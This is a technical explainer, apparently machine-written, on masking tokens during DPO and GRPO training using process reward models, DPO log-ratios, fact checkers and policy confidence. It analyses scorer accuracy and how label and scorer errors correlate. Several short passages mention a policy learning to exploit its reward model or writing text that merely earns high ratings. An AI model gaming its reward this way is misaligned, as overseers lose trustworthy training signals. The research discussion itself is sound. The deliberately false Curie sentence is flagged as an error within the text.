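# Letting a reward model choose which parts of a response the policy learns from

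## What it means to drop part of a response from training

Much of a language model's behaviour comes from training on judged responses. A person or a program gives each finished response one overall label, such as preferred or rejected, correct or incorrect, and the training algorithm then makes the model more or less likely to write that response again. The label covers the whole response, although most responses mix good parts with bad ones. Some training methods address this by adding a second learned model, the scorer, which rates the words, sentences or reasoning steps inside the response. Where a part's rating disagrees with the overall label, the algorithm leaves that part out of the update. If the scorer is right, this protects good text from being penalised for faults elsewhere in the response, but the scorer is also a trained model and has faults of its own.

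### Six sentences under one label

Suppose a user asks who Marie Curie was, and a model answers in six sentences: "Curie grew up in Warsaw. She moved to Paris in 1891 and studied at the Sorbonne. She married Pierre Curie in 1895. In 1898 the couple announced the discovery of polonium and radium. In 1903 they shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with Henri Becquerel. In 1911 she won a second Nobel Prize, in medicine."

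The 1911 prize was for chemistry, so an annotator who knows this correctly rejects the answer in favor of an accurate one. But five of the answer's six sentences are true, and ordinary training lowers the probability of all six.

The reason lies in how a model assigns probability to text. It writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The policy is the model under training, seen as a rule that gives a probability to every possible next token. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it, and $\theta$ for the model's adjustable parameters. The log-probability of the response is then a sum over its tokens, as Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) set out in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*:

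$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_T$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, and $\ell_t$ is $\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, the log-probability of one token given everything before it. A training step lowers the left side by changing the terms on the right, which include those for "Warsaw" and "polonium" as well as the one for "medicine".

### Preference pairs and DPO

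A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, one marked preferred ($y_w$) and one rejected ($y_l$). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a policy on such pairs without first building a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, compares the policy with a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Let $h(y) = \log\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$, which is positive when the policy gives a response a higher probability than the reference model does. DPO minimises this loss:

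$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the pairs, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this training, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss ties the policy to it. For one pair, a step that reduces the loss moves the parameters in the direction

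$$\beta\, w \left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right]$$

where $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient, the direction in parameter space that raises a quantity fastest. The weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the policy still ranks the pair the wrong way round. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, points out that all tokens in both responses share this one weight. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are identical, so $w$ is 0.5. With $\beta$ at its common setting of 0.1, every token in the Curie answer gets the coefficient −0.05, whether it belongs to the Warsaw sentence or the medicine sentence.

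How much harm this does depends on the preferred answer. If that answer also mentions Warsaw, training on it makes the mention more likely, which roughly offsets the decrease from the rejected answer. Nothing offsets the decrease for a true sentence that appears only in the rejected answer. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) aims to prevent this loss by dropping sentences whose factual rating contradicts the answer's label.

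### GRPO gives every token the same credit

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, needs no pairs. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, and each response $y^{(i)}$ gets a single reward $r_i$, from a reward model or from an outcome check, an automatic test of the final answer. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the algorithm, used groups of 64. The advantage of a response measures how much better or worse it did than its group:

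$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

with std the standard deviation. GRPO then computes one term for each token $t$ of each response $i$, and training maximises the average of these terms:

$$J_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

The average runs first over the tokens of a response, then over the $G$ responses in the group, and finally over prompts. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ compares a token's probability under the current policy with its probability under the slightly older policy that generated the response. Clipping that ratio to within $\varepsilon$ of 1 keeps one batch from changing a token's probability too much. $D_{\text{KL}}$ estimates how far the policy has drifted from the reference model, and $\beta$ again sets how strongly that drift is penalized.

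The advantage $A_i$ has no token index $t$, so every token in a response gets the same advantage. If two of eight solutions to a mathematics problem are right (reward 1) and six are wrong (reward 0), the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Every token of a right solution then gets +1.732, and every token of a wrong one gets −0.577, including those in correct steps. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives this uniform credit from the general theory of policy gradients. When the only reward arrives at the end and is not discounted, the reward still to come is the same from every position in the response, and so is the group mean that GRPO subtracts.

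Their proof leaves out clipping and the drift penalty, which both act on each token separately. The gradient of the log-probability also varies in size from token to token, and Shen and colleagues note that improbable tokens can dominate an update just because their gradients are larger. The reward therefore pushes every token of a response in the same direction, but tokens with equal advantage can still move by different amounts.

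A wrong solution is penalized most when it is the only one. If seven of the eight solutions are right, the standard deviation falls to 0.331 and the wrong solution gets −2.646 on every token, more than four times the penalty it would get if it were one of six failures. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this inflation among the algorithm's known biases.

Other responses in the group soften the effect. Suppose all eight solutions open with the same correct line of algebra. In the group with two right answers, two upward pushes of 1.732 cancel six downward pushes of 0.577 on that line, so only the parts that distinguish the failed solutions become less likely. *TTPO* (2026) describes this counterbalance in standard GRPO, and adds a token mask to a variant that lacks it because it applies GRPO only to failed responses. The cancellation is not reliable even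 in standard GRPO. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that penalising incorrect responses can lower the probability of correct ones, or barely let it rise. Reducing the penalty on the tokens most responsible for this improved mathematical reasoning in models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. There is therefore a case for selective training, but it is weaker than the Curie answer alone suggests.

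### The mask

A mask is a list of zeros and ones, one per token, that determines which tokens count in the training loss. Leaving out clipping, drift penalties and averaging constants, the masked gradient for one response is

$$g = \sum_t m_t\, A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad m_t \in \{0, 1\}$$

In GRPO, $A$ is the advantage of the response. In DPO, $A$ is $+\beta w$ for the preferred response and $-\beta w$ for the rejected one. When a model imitates a given text, $A$ is always 1. Rho-1 is a method that masks tokens in this setting.

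With a scorer that rates each part good or bad, four cases arise:

| Overall label | Scorer rates the part good | Scorer rates the part bad |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Keep, push up | **Drop** (disagreement) |
| Bad | **Drop** (disagreement) | Keep, push down |

An accurate scorer puts the first five Curie sentences in the lower left cell and the sixth in the lower right. The policy then learns from the rejected answer only that the 1911 prize was not for medicine.

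Dropping a token from training also requires deciding whether to drop its drift penalty. In the derivation in *DeepSeekMath*, each token's gradient has the coefficient $A + \beta(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta - 1)$. Masking only $A$ leaves the second term, which still pulls the dropped token's probability towards its value under the reference model. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) masks both terms. It selects tokens by position, without a scorer, dropping the final answer and training on the reasoning before it.

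### A dropped token still moves

Setting $m_t$ to zero removes a token's own term from the sum. It does not freeze the token's probability, because all tokens depend on the same parameters. For a small step of size $\eta$, the log-probability of a dropped token $u$ in its own context $c_u$ changes by roughly

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(u \mid c_u) \approx \eta \sum_t m_t\, A\, \big\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u \mid c_u),\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \big\rangle$$

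The angle brackets measure how closely two gradients point in the same direction. If a kept token's gradient resembles that of $u$, raising or lowering the probability of one partly does the same to the other. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a fuller version of this relation for how training on one text affects another.

*The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) tested the link directly. The experiment compared a token's log-probability after a normal update with its log-probability after an update that left out a chosen set of other tokens. Leaving out tokens that were coupled to it, according to the theory, made a larger and more consistent difference than leaving out random ones. Occurrences of the same token tended to be the most closely aligned, while pairs of different tokens usually contributed little. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports a similar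 pattern for whole responses, where training on one answer is expected to affect similar, valid answers most. In the Curie case, the penalty on "second Nobel Prize, in medicine" probably affects the dropped sentence about the Nobel Prize in Physics and has little effect on the one about her marriage.

Dropped text also remains as context. The model still conditions on the first five sentences when it computes the probability of the sixth, so it learns to avoid the false claim after that opening. Other training setups routinely do the same. For example, the search agents analysed in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) are trained with search results in the context but excluded from the loss.

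### A mask can veto an update but cannot reverse it

A scorer's ratings can also be used as a reward. If the algorithm adds a token score $s_t$ to the advantage, a true sentence in a failed response might get −0.577 + 1 = +0.423, and training makes it more likely even though the response was labelled a failure. In one variant in *DeepSeekMath*, the whole signal comes from a process reward model, which is trained to judge individual solution steps. The algorithm normalises the step scores across the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after it. *EP-GRPO* (2026) distinguishes the same four combinations of signs as the table above, but builds a token reward from them.

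Under a mask, $m_t A$ is either $A$ or zero. A high rating can remove the penalty on a token, and a low rating can remove its reinforcement, but neither can reverse the sign of the update. This limits what the policy gains by writing text that merely gets a high rating, because in a response with a bad label, such text avoids the penalty but isn't reinforced.

Reducing the amount of training signal seems to do little harm by itself. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, multiplied each token's advantage by a random number between 0 and 1 as a control. A 7-billion-parameter model trained that way averaged 51.1 on mathematics benchmarks, against 51.3 for plain GRPO and 53.7 for their best non-random weighting. The comparison is only suggestive, because random weights scale down a token's contribution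 while a hard mask removes it entirely. Still, a masked run that does no worse than an unmasked one is weak evidence that its scorer selects tokens better than chance.

The four-case rule keeps only updates that match the scorer's rating, so parts rated good can only be pushed up and parts rated bad can only be pushed down. The label determines only whether a part is updated. If the scorer always rates a certain kind of text good, its vetoes block every direct downward push on that text, however many bad labels the text receives.

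### Wrong labels and wrong scorers

Label noise occurs when a response's overall label is wrong for one of its parts. The five true Curie sentences have noisy labels, even though the annotator made no mistake about the answer as a whole. The mask is meant to drop these sentences from training.

A blind spot is a kind of text that the scorer consistently misjudges. Scattered mistakes are less serious because the scorer will rate the same kind of text correctly in other responses, and the policy will learn from the label there. With a blind spot, the policy never learns from the label on that kind of text. This can cause entrenchment, in which the policy keeps or acquires a fault because the scorer removed the training signal against it.

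The eight mathematics solutions show how a policy could acquire a bad habit. Suppose five of the six wrong solutions, and one of the two right ones, divide by a quantity without checking that it is not zero. If we count only advantages, plain GRPO gives this step a total of 1.732 − 5 × 0.577, or about −1.15, and so discourages it. A scorer that always rates the step good removes the five penalties but keeps the one reward, which leaves a total of +1.732. Training then reinforces the mistake, even though no individual update has changed sign.

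A self-confirming loop is repeated training in which the policy's own beliefs shape the scores used to train it. This can happen when the scorer is a copy of the policy or learns from the policy's output. A false belief can then affect the scores, and the resulting mask can keep training from correcting that belief.

The ratings alone don't distinguish the two kinds of disagreement. A true sentence in a rejected answer and a false sentence that the scorer rates as true both fall in the lower left cell, and the algorithm drops both. Whether these methods help therefore depends on when dropping removes errors in the labels and when it removes evidence that would have corrected the scorer.

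### History: learning from noisy labels

By 2018, researchers had worked on learning from wrong labels for about three decades, mostly in classification, where the choice was whether to keep or drop a whole example. One approach, small-loss selection, relies on neural networks tending to learn clean, easy patterns before they memorise wrong labels. Early in training, the examples a network already fits well are more likely to have correct labels, so the algorithm trains on those and skips the rest. But a network that picks its own examples also trains on its own selection errors, which reinforces them. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) trained two networks side by side and let each choose the small-loss examples for the other. On images of handwritten digits with 45% of the labels switched to a similar class, co-teaching reached 87.6% test accuracy, against 80.9% for a single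 network choosing for itself and 56.5% with no selection.

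## Choosing the model that scores the parts

Co-teaching relies on two networks making different mistakes, and a mask similarly relies on its scorer making different mistakes from the overall labels and the policy. If the scorer shares the labels' errors, it agrees with wrong labels and the noise stays in training. Such a mask achieves little but does little harm. A scorer that shares the policy's errors does more damage, because the mask then keeps the policy's faults from being corrected. Independence from the policy is therefore more important than independence from the labels, though a good scorer has both.

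The four main kinds of scorer are a DPO-trained model compared with its starting point, a process reward model, a sentence-level fact checker, and the policy's own confidence.

### A DPO-trained model compared with its starting point

Training a model on preference pairs with DPO also produces a token scorer, without requiring token-level labels. The scorer compares the trained model with a copy from before the training. A token gets a positive score if training raised its probability and a negative score if training lowered it. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) builds such a scorer from a random sample of the preference data and uses it to choose tokens for training a larger policy.

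The justification comes from Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, who treat each token as a separate decision. Write $s_t$ for the prompt plus all tokens before position $t$, and $r(s_t, y_t)$ for the unknown reward of writing $y_t$ there. The ideal policy $\pi^*$ earns the highest total reward after paying a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting from the reference model. Let $V^*(s_t)$ be the total that this policy can expect from $s_t$ onwards, with $V^* = 0$ once the response has ended. The value of writing one particular token and then continuing ideally is

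$$Q^*(s_t, y_t) = r(s_t, y_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t) + V^*(s_{t+1})$$

The ideal policy gives each token a probability that grows exponentially with this value:

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t) = \exp\big([Q^*(s_t, y_t) - V^*(s_t)]/\beta\big)$$

Taking logarithms gives $\beta \log \pi^* = Q^* - V^*(s_t)$. Substituting the first equation for $Q^*$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(s_t, y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} + V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t+1})$$

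Now add this up over the whole response. Every intermediate $V^*$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the last one is zero, which leaves

$$\sum_t r(s_t, y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + V^*(s_1)$$

The state $s_1$ is just the prompt, so $V^*(s_1)$ is the same for both responses in a preference pair and cancels when DPO subtracts one response's total reward from the other's. The value terms in a single token's reward, $V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t+1})$, do not cancel this way. Yang and colleagues note that $V^*(s_1)$ has no effect on preferences, and then use $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the token reward, which leaves out these terms at every position.

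### Why response labels do not fix a token's score

The log-ratio is one of many valid ways to divide a response's total reward among its tokens. If $\Phi$ is any function of the text so far that is zero for the bare prompt and for a finished response, then adding $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to every token's reward leaves every response's total unchanged, and therefore every preference too. *RED* (2024), a method for spreading a response's reward over its tokens, presents this freedom as a strength, since DPO can implicitly represent any such redistribution. It is a weakness when choosing a mask, because the mask depends on how the total is divided.

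In the Curie answer, suppose the true reward is −1 for the medicine sentence and 0 for the other five. Let $\Phi$ be −1 just after the fifth sentence and 0 everywhere else. The fifth sentence, which correctly reports the shared physics prize, now has a reward of −1, while the medicine sentence has 0 and a correct sentence about chemistry in its place would have +1. The faulty answer still totals −1 and the corrected answer still totals 0, so no number of labels on whole answers can show which set of sentence rewards is right or determine the score of a single token.

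The log-ratio divides credit among tokens by convention. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows that when the whole reward arrives at the end of the response, a token's ideal log-ratio equals how much that token changes a soft average of the final reward over the ways the reference model might continue. A token's score therefore depends on what the reference model was likely to write next.

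Suppose a finished answer gets −1 if it contains the medicine error and 0 otherwise, that $\beta$ is 0.1, and that the soft average is close to 0 before the sixth sentence begins. If the reference model completes "a second Nobel Prize, in" with "medicine" half the time and "chemistry" the other half, the average just before that word is about −0.07, and "medicine" gets −0.93. If it writes "medicine" 99% of the time, the average has already fallen to −0.46 before the word appears. The scores of the sentence's opening words then add up to −0.46, and "medicine" gets only −0.54. A mask based on the sign of the score would treat those opening words as bad and keep the penalty on them, even though they are true. Ranking the tokens doesn't solve the problem, because the shift differs from token to token and can change their order.

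Real scores also differ from the ideal ones, and the evidence on how well they locate errors is mixed. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, then changed the salary to 250K and the entry-level position to a management one. The scores of a 2.8-billion-parameter model picked out both changes and stayed about the same elsewhere. That example is qualitative, as is one in *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), where DPO's token scores were imprecise. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, found limited overlap between the top-scoring tokens early in training and those at the end, so the mask depends on when training stops. The scores also fluctuated more at positions where the reference model was uncertain (rank correlation 0.86).

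### How process reward models learn what a correct step is

A process reward model usually outputs the probability that each step is correct. In practice, the meaning of "correct" depends on the training labels.

People supplied the labels in PRM800K, a public collection of about 800,000 judgements on steps of mathematics solutions. These labels concern the step itself, but they are expensive. Math-Shepherd instead has a language model continue the solution several times from a given step, and gives the step a good label if the continuations reach the known answer. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a label measures the expected success of what follows, not the correctness of the step. A wrong step can get a good label if the sampling model usually recovers from it, and a sound step towards a proof can get a bad label if the model cannot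 finish the proof. If the policy itself writes the continuations, its weaknesses affect the labels used to train the scorer.

Training on outcomes alone avoids the sampling. Jia and colleagues have the scorer estimate, after each step, the probability $p_t$ that the solution already contains an error. They combine the estimates into one prediction for the whole solution:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_t w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

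Training compares $\hat{p}$ with whether the final answer was wrong. The weights favour the steps that look most suspect, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly. When the researchers used only the largest $p_t$, the scorer soon stopped making meaningful predictions at any step but the last. In every version, a solution can still reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and the outcome label then trains the scorer to rate the faulty step as sound.

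Ordinary reward models also train on outcomes, but the training uses only their score for the finished response. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) tested whether such models could pick the better of two responses from the first half of each. They were right 48% to 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Adding two training terms, which pull each intermediate score towards the next score and towards the final one, raised accuracy to between 58% and 89%, depending on the base model. Scorers trained in the DPO style were right 74% to 80% of the time. Nikulkov notes that the improved scores predict how a response will probably turn out, which can differ from the quality of the text so far. As with the DPO log-ratio, a sound step can therefore lose points because the response is likely to go wrong after it.

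Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained a scorer without labels. They inserted a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution and measured the probability a language model assigned to each sign. They then trained the scorer, starting from the same language model, to choose the error positions that made the signs most probable across a batch of solutions. Prompting the language model to judge each solution gave an average score of 37 on the benchmark described below, and this self-training raised it to 48.

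### How often these models find the first wrong step

ProcessBench is a set of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from grade school to olympiad level. The scorer must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on solutions with an error and the accuracy on correct solutions. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) collects results for many scorers. The middle columns below give the two accuracies on Omni-MATH, the olympiad-level subset on which older scorers do especially badly.

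| Scorer | First error found, Omni-MATH | Correct solution accepted, Omni-MATH | Average F1, all subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B (sampled continuations) | 14.2% | 73.0% | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM800K, 7B (human step labels) | 29.8% | 86.1% | 56.5 |
| GenPRM, 7B (writes an analysis before judging) | 68.8% | 79.7% | 74.3 |
| GPRM, 14B (also reads the later steps) | 72.5% | 78.3% | 75.8 |

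For a mask, the first of these columns matters most, because an error that the scorer misses goes unpenalized. The PRM800K model in the table accepts 86% of correct solutions but finds the first error in only 30% of faulty ones, so a scorer can do well on correct work and still leave most errors unpenalized.

Outcome-trained scorers still trail on this test. Nikulkov's scored 44.9 and a DPO-style scorer 43.2, both with 8 billion parameters. A 72-billion-parameter model trained on step labels scored 78.3, though some of that gap must come from size. Jia and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training several scorers on the same solutions from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. Their outcome-only method scored 40.2, the DPO-style scorer 32.5, and the scorer trained on Math-Shepherd's sampled labels 27.8. Sampling continuations takes more compute and, in this comparison, was also less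 accurate.

The best recent results are in the mid-80s. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on PRM800K to train a 4-billion-parameter model to reason before it judges, and it scored 83.0. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 84.7 with prompting alone.

### Accuracy outside the training domain

The same 4-billion-parameter model did much worse on proofs. When it judged whether proofs of International Mathematical Olympiad problems were fully correct, its balanced accuracy was 57.0, where guessing gives 50. It accepted about 79% of the proofs, although human graders had marked only 30% of them correct. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 85.4 on the same test, so the task is feasible for a model.

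Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained another copy of the base model on proofs whose steps they had checked with Lean, a program that verifies formal mathematics. It reached 66.4 on the olympiad proofs, but on ProcessBench it scored 74.9, barely above the untrained model's 74.3. Part of that difference comes from different labeling standards, because the Lean labels count some missing justifications as errors and ProcessBench doesn't.

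For *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first error in 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems. They found that existing scorers detected errors markedly less well in these subjects than in mathematics. Process reward models tended to miss errors, while general language models tended to report too many.

Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) found both kinds of mistake when they tested general process reward models on a data-analysis agent in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*. In one case, the agent's code ran without errors but failed to draw part of a map, and the reward model marked the step correct. In others, the agent guessed a column name and learned from the resulting error message, but the reward model treated the useful attempt as a failure. Using these reward models to pick the best of several answers worked no better than taking the most common answer.

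### Dividing a step's score among its tokens

Process reward models score steps, while the loss works on tokens. The simplest solution is to give every token its step's rating. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, instead estimate how much the step's reward $R$ would fall if an empty padding token replaced token $i$:

$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R \cdot (e_i - e_{\varnothing})$$

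Here $e_i$ is the vector that represents the token inside the reward model and $e_{\varnothing}$ is the padding token's vector. One forward and one backward pass give the estimate for every token, with no further training. Adding token rewards built this way to GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 48.0 to 53.8. But plain GRPO had no process reward model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of splitting steps into tokens.

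The method worked better when it used only the size of $I_i$ and ignored its sign. This matters for masking because size shows only which tokens influenced the score, and a mask must also separate good tokens from bad ones. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates can be noisy, so they keep the step's own reward as a baseline. Attribution also cannot correct a wrong step score, since it only determines which tokens receive the error.

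### Fact checkers and the policy's own confidence

A sentence-level fact checker, as in Mask-DPO, rates each sentence true or false, typically by comparing it with a reference text. Its main advantage is that its evidence is independent of both the preference label and the policy. In the Curie case, it can check the claim about the 1911 prize against an encyclopedia entry, so an error by the annotator or the policy doesn't affect the rating. However, the checker has no evidence for claims that the reference text doesn't cover. It also rates only truth, so its ratings will conflict with correct preference labels when people reject answers for other reasons, such as rudeness or irrelevance.

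Using the policy's own confidence as the score requires no extra computation, because training already computes the probability of every token. ConfPO uses this score to select tokens in preference pairs. But a policy that has wrongly learned that the 1911 prize was for medicine will write "medicine" with high confidence. If the mask treats confidence as a sign of quality, it removes the penalty from confident errors like this one, where the penalty is most needed.

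More elaborate versions compare the policy's predictions in two contexts. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) runs a finished response through the policy with and without the information that a check relies on, such as the reference answer, and measures how much the predictions for each token change. This shows which tokens are relevant to the check, but not whether they are good or bad. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) tested related scores, which assign credit using the policy's token probabilities when it is given extra information. Two of these scores separated good from bad with AUCs of 0.512 and 0.416, where 0.5 is chance. All five training set-ups that used such token scores finished below plain GRPO on a mathematics competition. These set-ups used the scores as rewards, so the result is evidence against the scores more than against masking.

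### Whose errors each scorer shares

The table compares the scorers by how independent their errors are. Direct measurements are rare, so the entries are inferences based on what each scorer learns from.

| Scorer | Shares the labels' errors | Shares the policy's errors |
|---|---|---|
| DPO log-ratio | Strongly, if it trains on the same pairs | Partly, if it starts from the same base model |
| Process reward model, human step labels | Little | Little, unless it starts from the same base model |
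| Process reward model, sampled continuations | Where the answer check is wrong | Strongly, if the policy writes the continuations |
| Process reward model, outcomes alone | Strongly, if it trains on the same outcomes | Partly, if it starts from the same base model |
| Unsupervised process reward model | Little | Strongly, if it starts from the policy |
| Sentence-level fact checker | Little | Little, where the reference text covers the claim |
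| Policy's own confidence | Increasingly, as the policy learns from the labels | Completely |

A DPO scorer can still correct some label noise even though it shares the labels' biases. True statements about Warsaw will appear in both preferred and rejected answers, so their scores tend to even out over many pairs. But if annotators consistently prefer confident answers, the scorer learns the same preference and the mask can't remove it.

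Human labels evidently do not guarantee a robust scorer, which complicates the table. Gadetsky and colleagues used their unsupervised scorer as the only reward for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and the policy did not learn to exploit it by the end of training. A scorer with the same architecture, trained on human step labels, collapsed within 50 iterations. However, the unsupervised scorer came from a different model in the policy's family, and it was again used as a reward, not as a mask.

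Using a scorer from another developer doesn't guarantee independent errors either. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues gave 200 proofs to three Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model labelled every step correctly in 72% to 80% of the proofs. If their errors had been independent, all four would have been expected to fail on fewer than one proof, but they all failed on 26. Some proofs are harder than others, which would explain part of the overlap, but shared errors make a mask worse whatever their cause.

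Some of these 26 proofs may be mislabeled, so all four models may have been right about them. Claude Opus 5 reviewed steps that the Lean procedure had marked as mathematical errors, without seeing those labels. In each of the two largest error classes, it judged 13 of 30 steps sound. According to the researchers, most of these steps were correct, but their formal versions had failed for technical reasons.

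## Testing whether the scorer or the label is wrong when they disagree

Researchers could check the disputed proof steps one by one. A mask drops disputed parts without checking them, so it works best if the label is usually wrong when it disagrees with the scorer. How often the label is wrong in these cases depends on the error rates of the label and the scorer, and on how often both are wrong about the same part.

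### The two error rates

Let $e$ be the share of parts for which the overall label is wrong, and $s$ the share that the scorer misjudges. Assume that both judgements can only be "good" or "bad", and that their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The label alone is wrong in a share $e(1-s)$ of parts, and the scorer alone in a share $(1-e)s$, so the scorer is right in this share of disagreements:

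$$\frac{e(1-s)}{e(1-s) + (1-e)s}$$

The two terms in the denominator differ by $e - s$, so the scorer is right in more than half of disagreements only when the label error rate $e$ exceeds the scorer's error rate $s$. If labels are wrong for 30% of parts and the scorer for 10%, the scorer is right in 0.27/0.34, or 79%, of disagreements. If 5% of labels are wrong and the scorer's error rate stays at 10%, the scorer is right in 0.045/0.14, or 32%.

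Even in the 5% case, the mask reduces the share of wrong labels, to 0.6%. Under independence, it does so whenever $s$ is below one half. But for every 100 parts, the mask removes 9.5 correct labels along with 4.5 wrong ones, and the scorer misjudged every part whose correct label was removed. Removing those labels matters most when the parts fall in a blind spot.

The value of $e$ can differ greatly between rejected and preferred responses, and a single average over both hides this difference. The label on the rejected Curie answer is wrong for five of its six sentences, so a scorer with a 10% error rate would be right in 98% of disagreements on answers like that. The same scorer would be right in only 32% of disagreements on preferred answers where one sentence in twenty is false.

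Estimates of label error for whole responses also vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the error rate at 3.6% for HelpSteer and 47.8% for SHP, two public collections of human preferences. At those rates, a scorer that errs 10% of the time would be right in 25% of its disagreements with HelpSteer labels and 89% of those with SHP labels.

A scorer can be more accurate than the labels it learned from if the label errors are random, because random errors tend to average out, unlike consistent ones. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four preference datasets at random. Reward models trained on the altered data still reached 79% to 95% of their best accuracy, because the flips mostly made them less confident.

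### When both are wrong about the same part

If $e$ is still 30% and $s$ is still 10%, but both are wrong on 8% of parts instead of the 3% expected under independence, then the label alone is wrong on 22% and the scorer alone on 2%. The scorer is therefore right in 22/24, or 92%, of disagreements. But the mask keeps the 8% that both got wrong along with the 68% that both got right, so 10.5% of the kept labels are wrong, compared with 4.5% under independence.

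| Label wrong | Scorer wrong | Both wrong | Parts in disagreement | Scorer right when they disagree | Kept labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 3% (independent) | 34% | 79% | 4.5% |
| 30% | 10% | 8% | 24% | 92% | 10.5% |
| 30% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 100% | 12.5% |
| 5% | 10% | 0.5% (independent) | 14% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 10% | 4% | 7% | 14% | 4.3% |

When the scorer is more accurate than the label, auditing only their disagreements makes the scorer look better as the two share more errors. At 10% overlap, every scorer error coincides with a label error, so an auditor who checked only disagreements would conclude that the scorer was perfect.

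Language models often make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges, which together gave about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. If a language model also supplied the training labels, and its errors had the same correlation with the scorer's, 8.2% of the kept labels would be wrong in the example with 30% and 10% error rates.

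A better scorer doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap in errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated among more accurate models, and among models that share a developer or base architecture. Changing the type of judge may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), two kinds of automatic grader agreed with each other more than with the labels, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

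Shared errors are hard to detect from the judgements alone. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that methods for estimating accuracy without known answers typically assume independent errors, and that a consistent shared error leaves no contradiction to find. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) proved a related limit for people in *From Observation to Intervention*. In their model, no method that uses only a user's choices can distinguish a user with a fixed bias from an unbiased user in a different environment. An audit therefore needs evidence from outside the judgements.

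### Auditing agreements as well as disagreements

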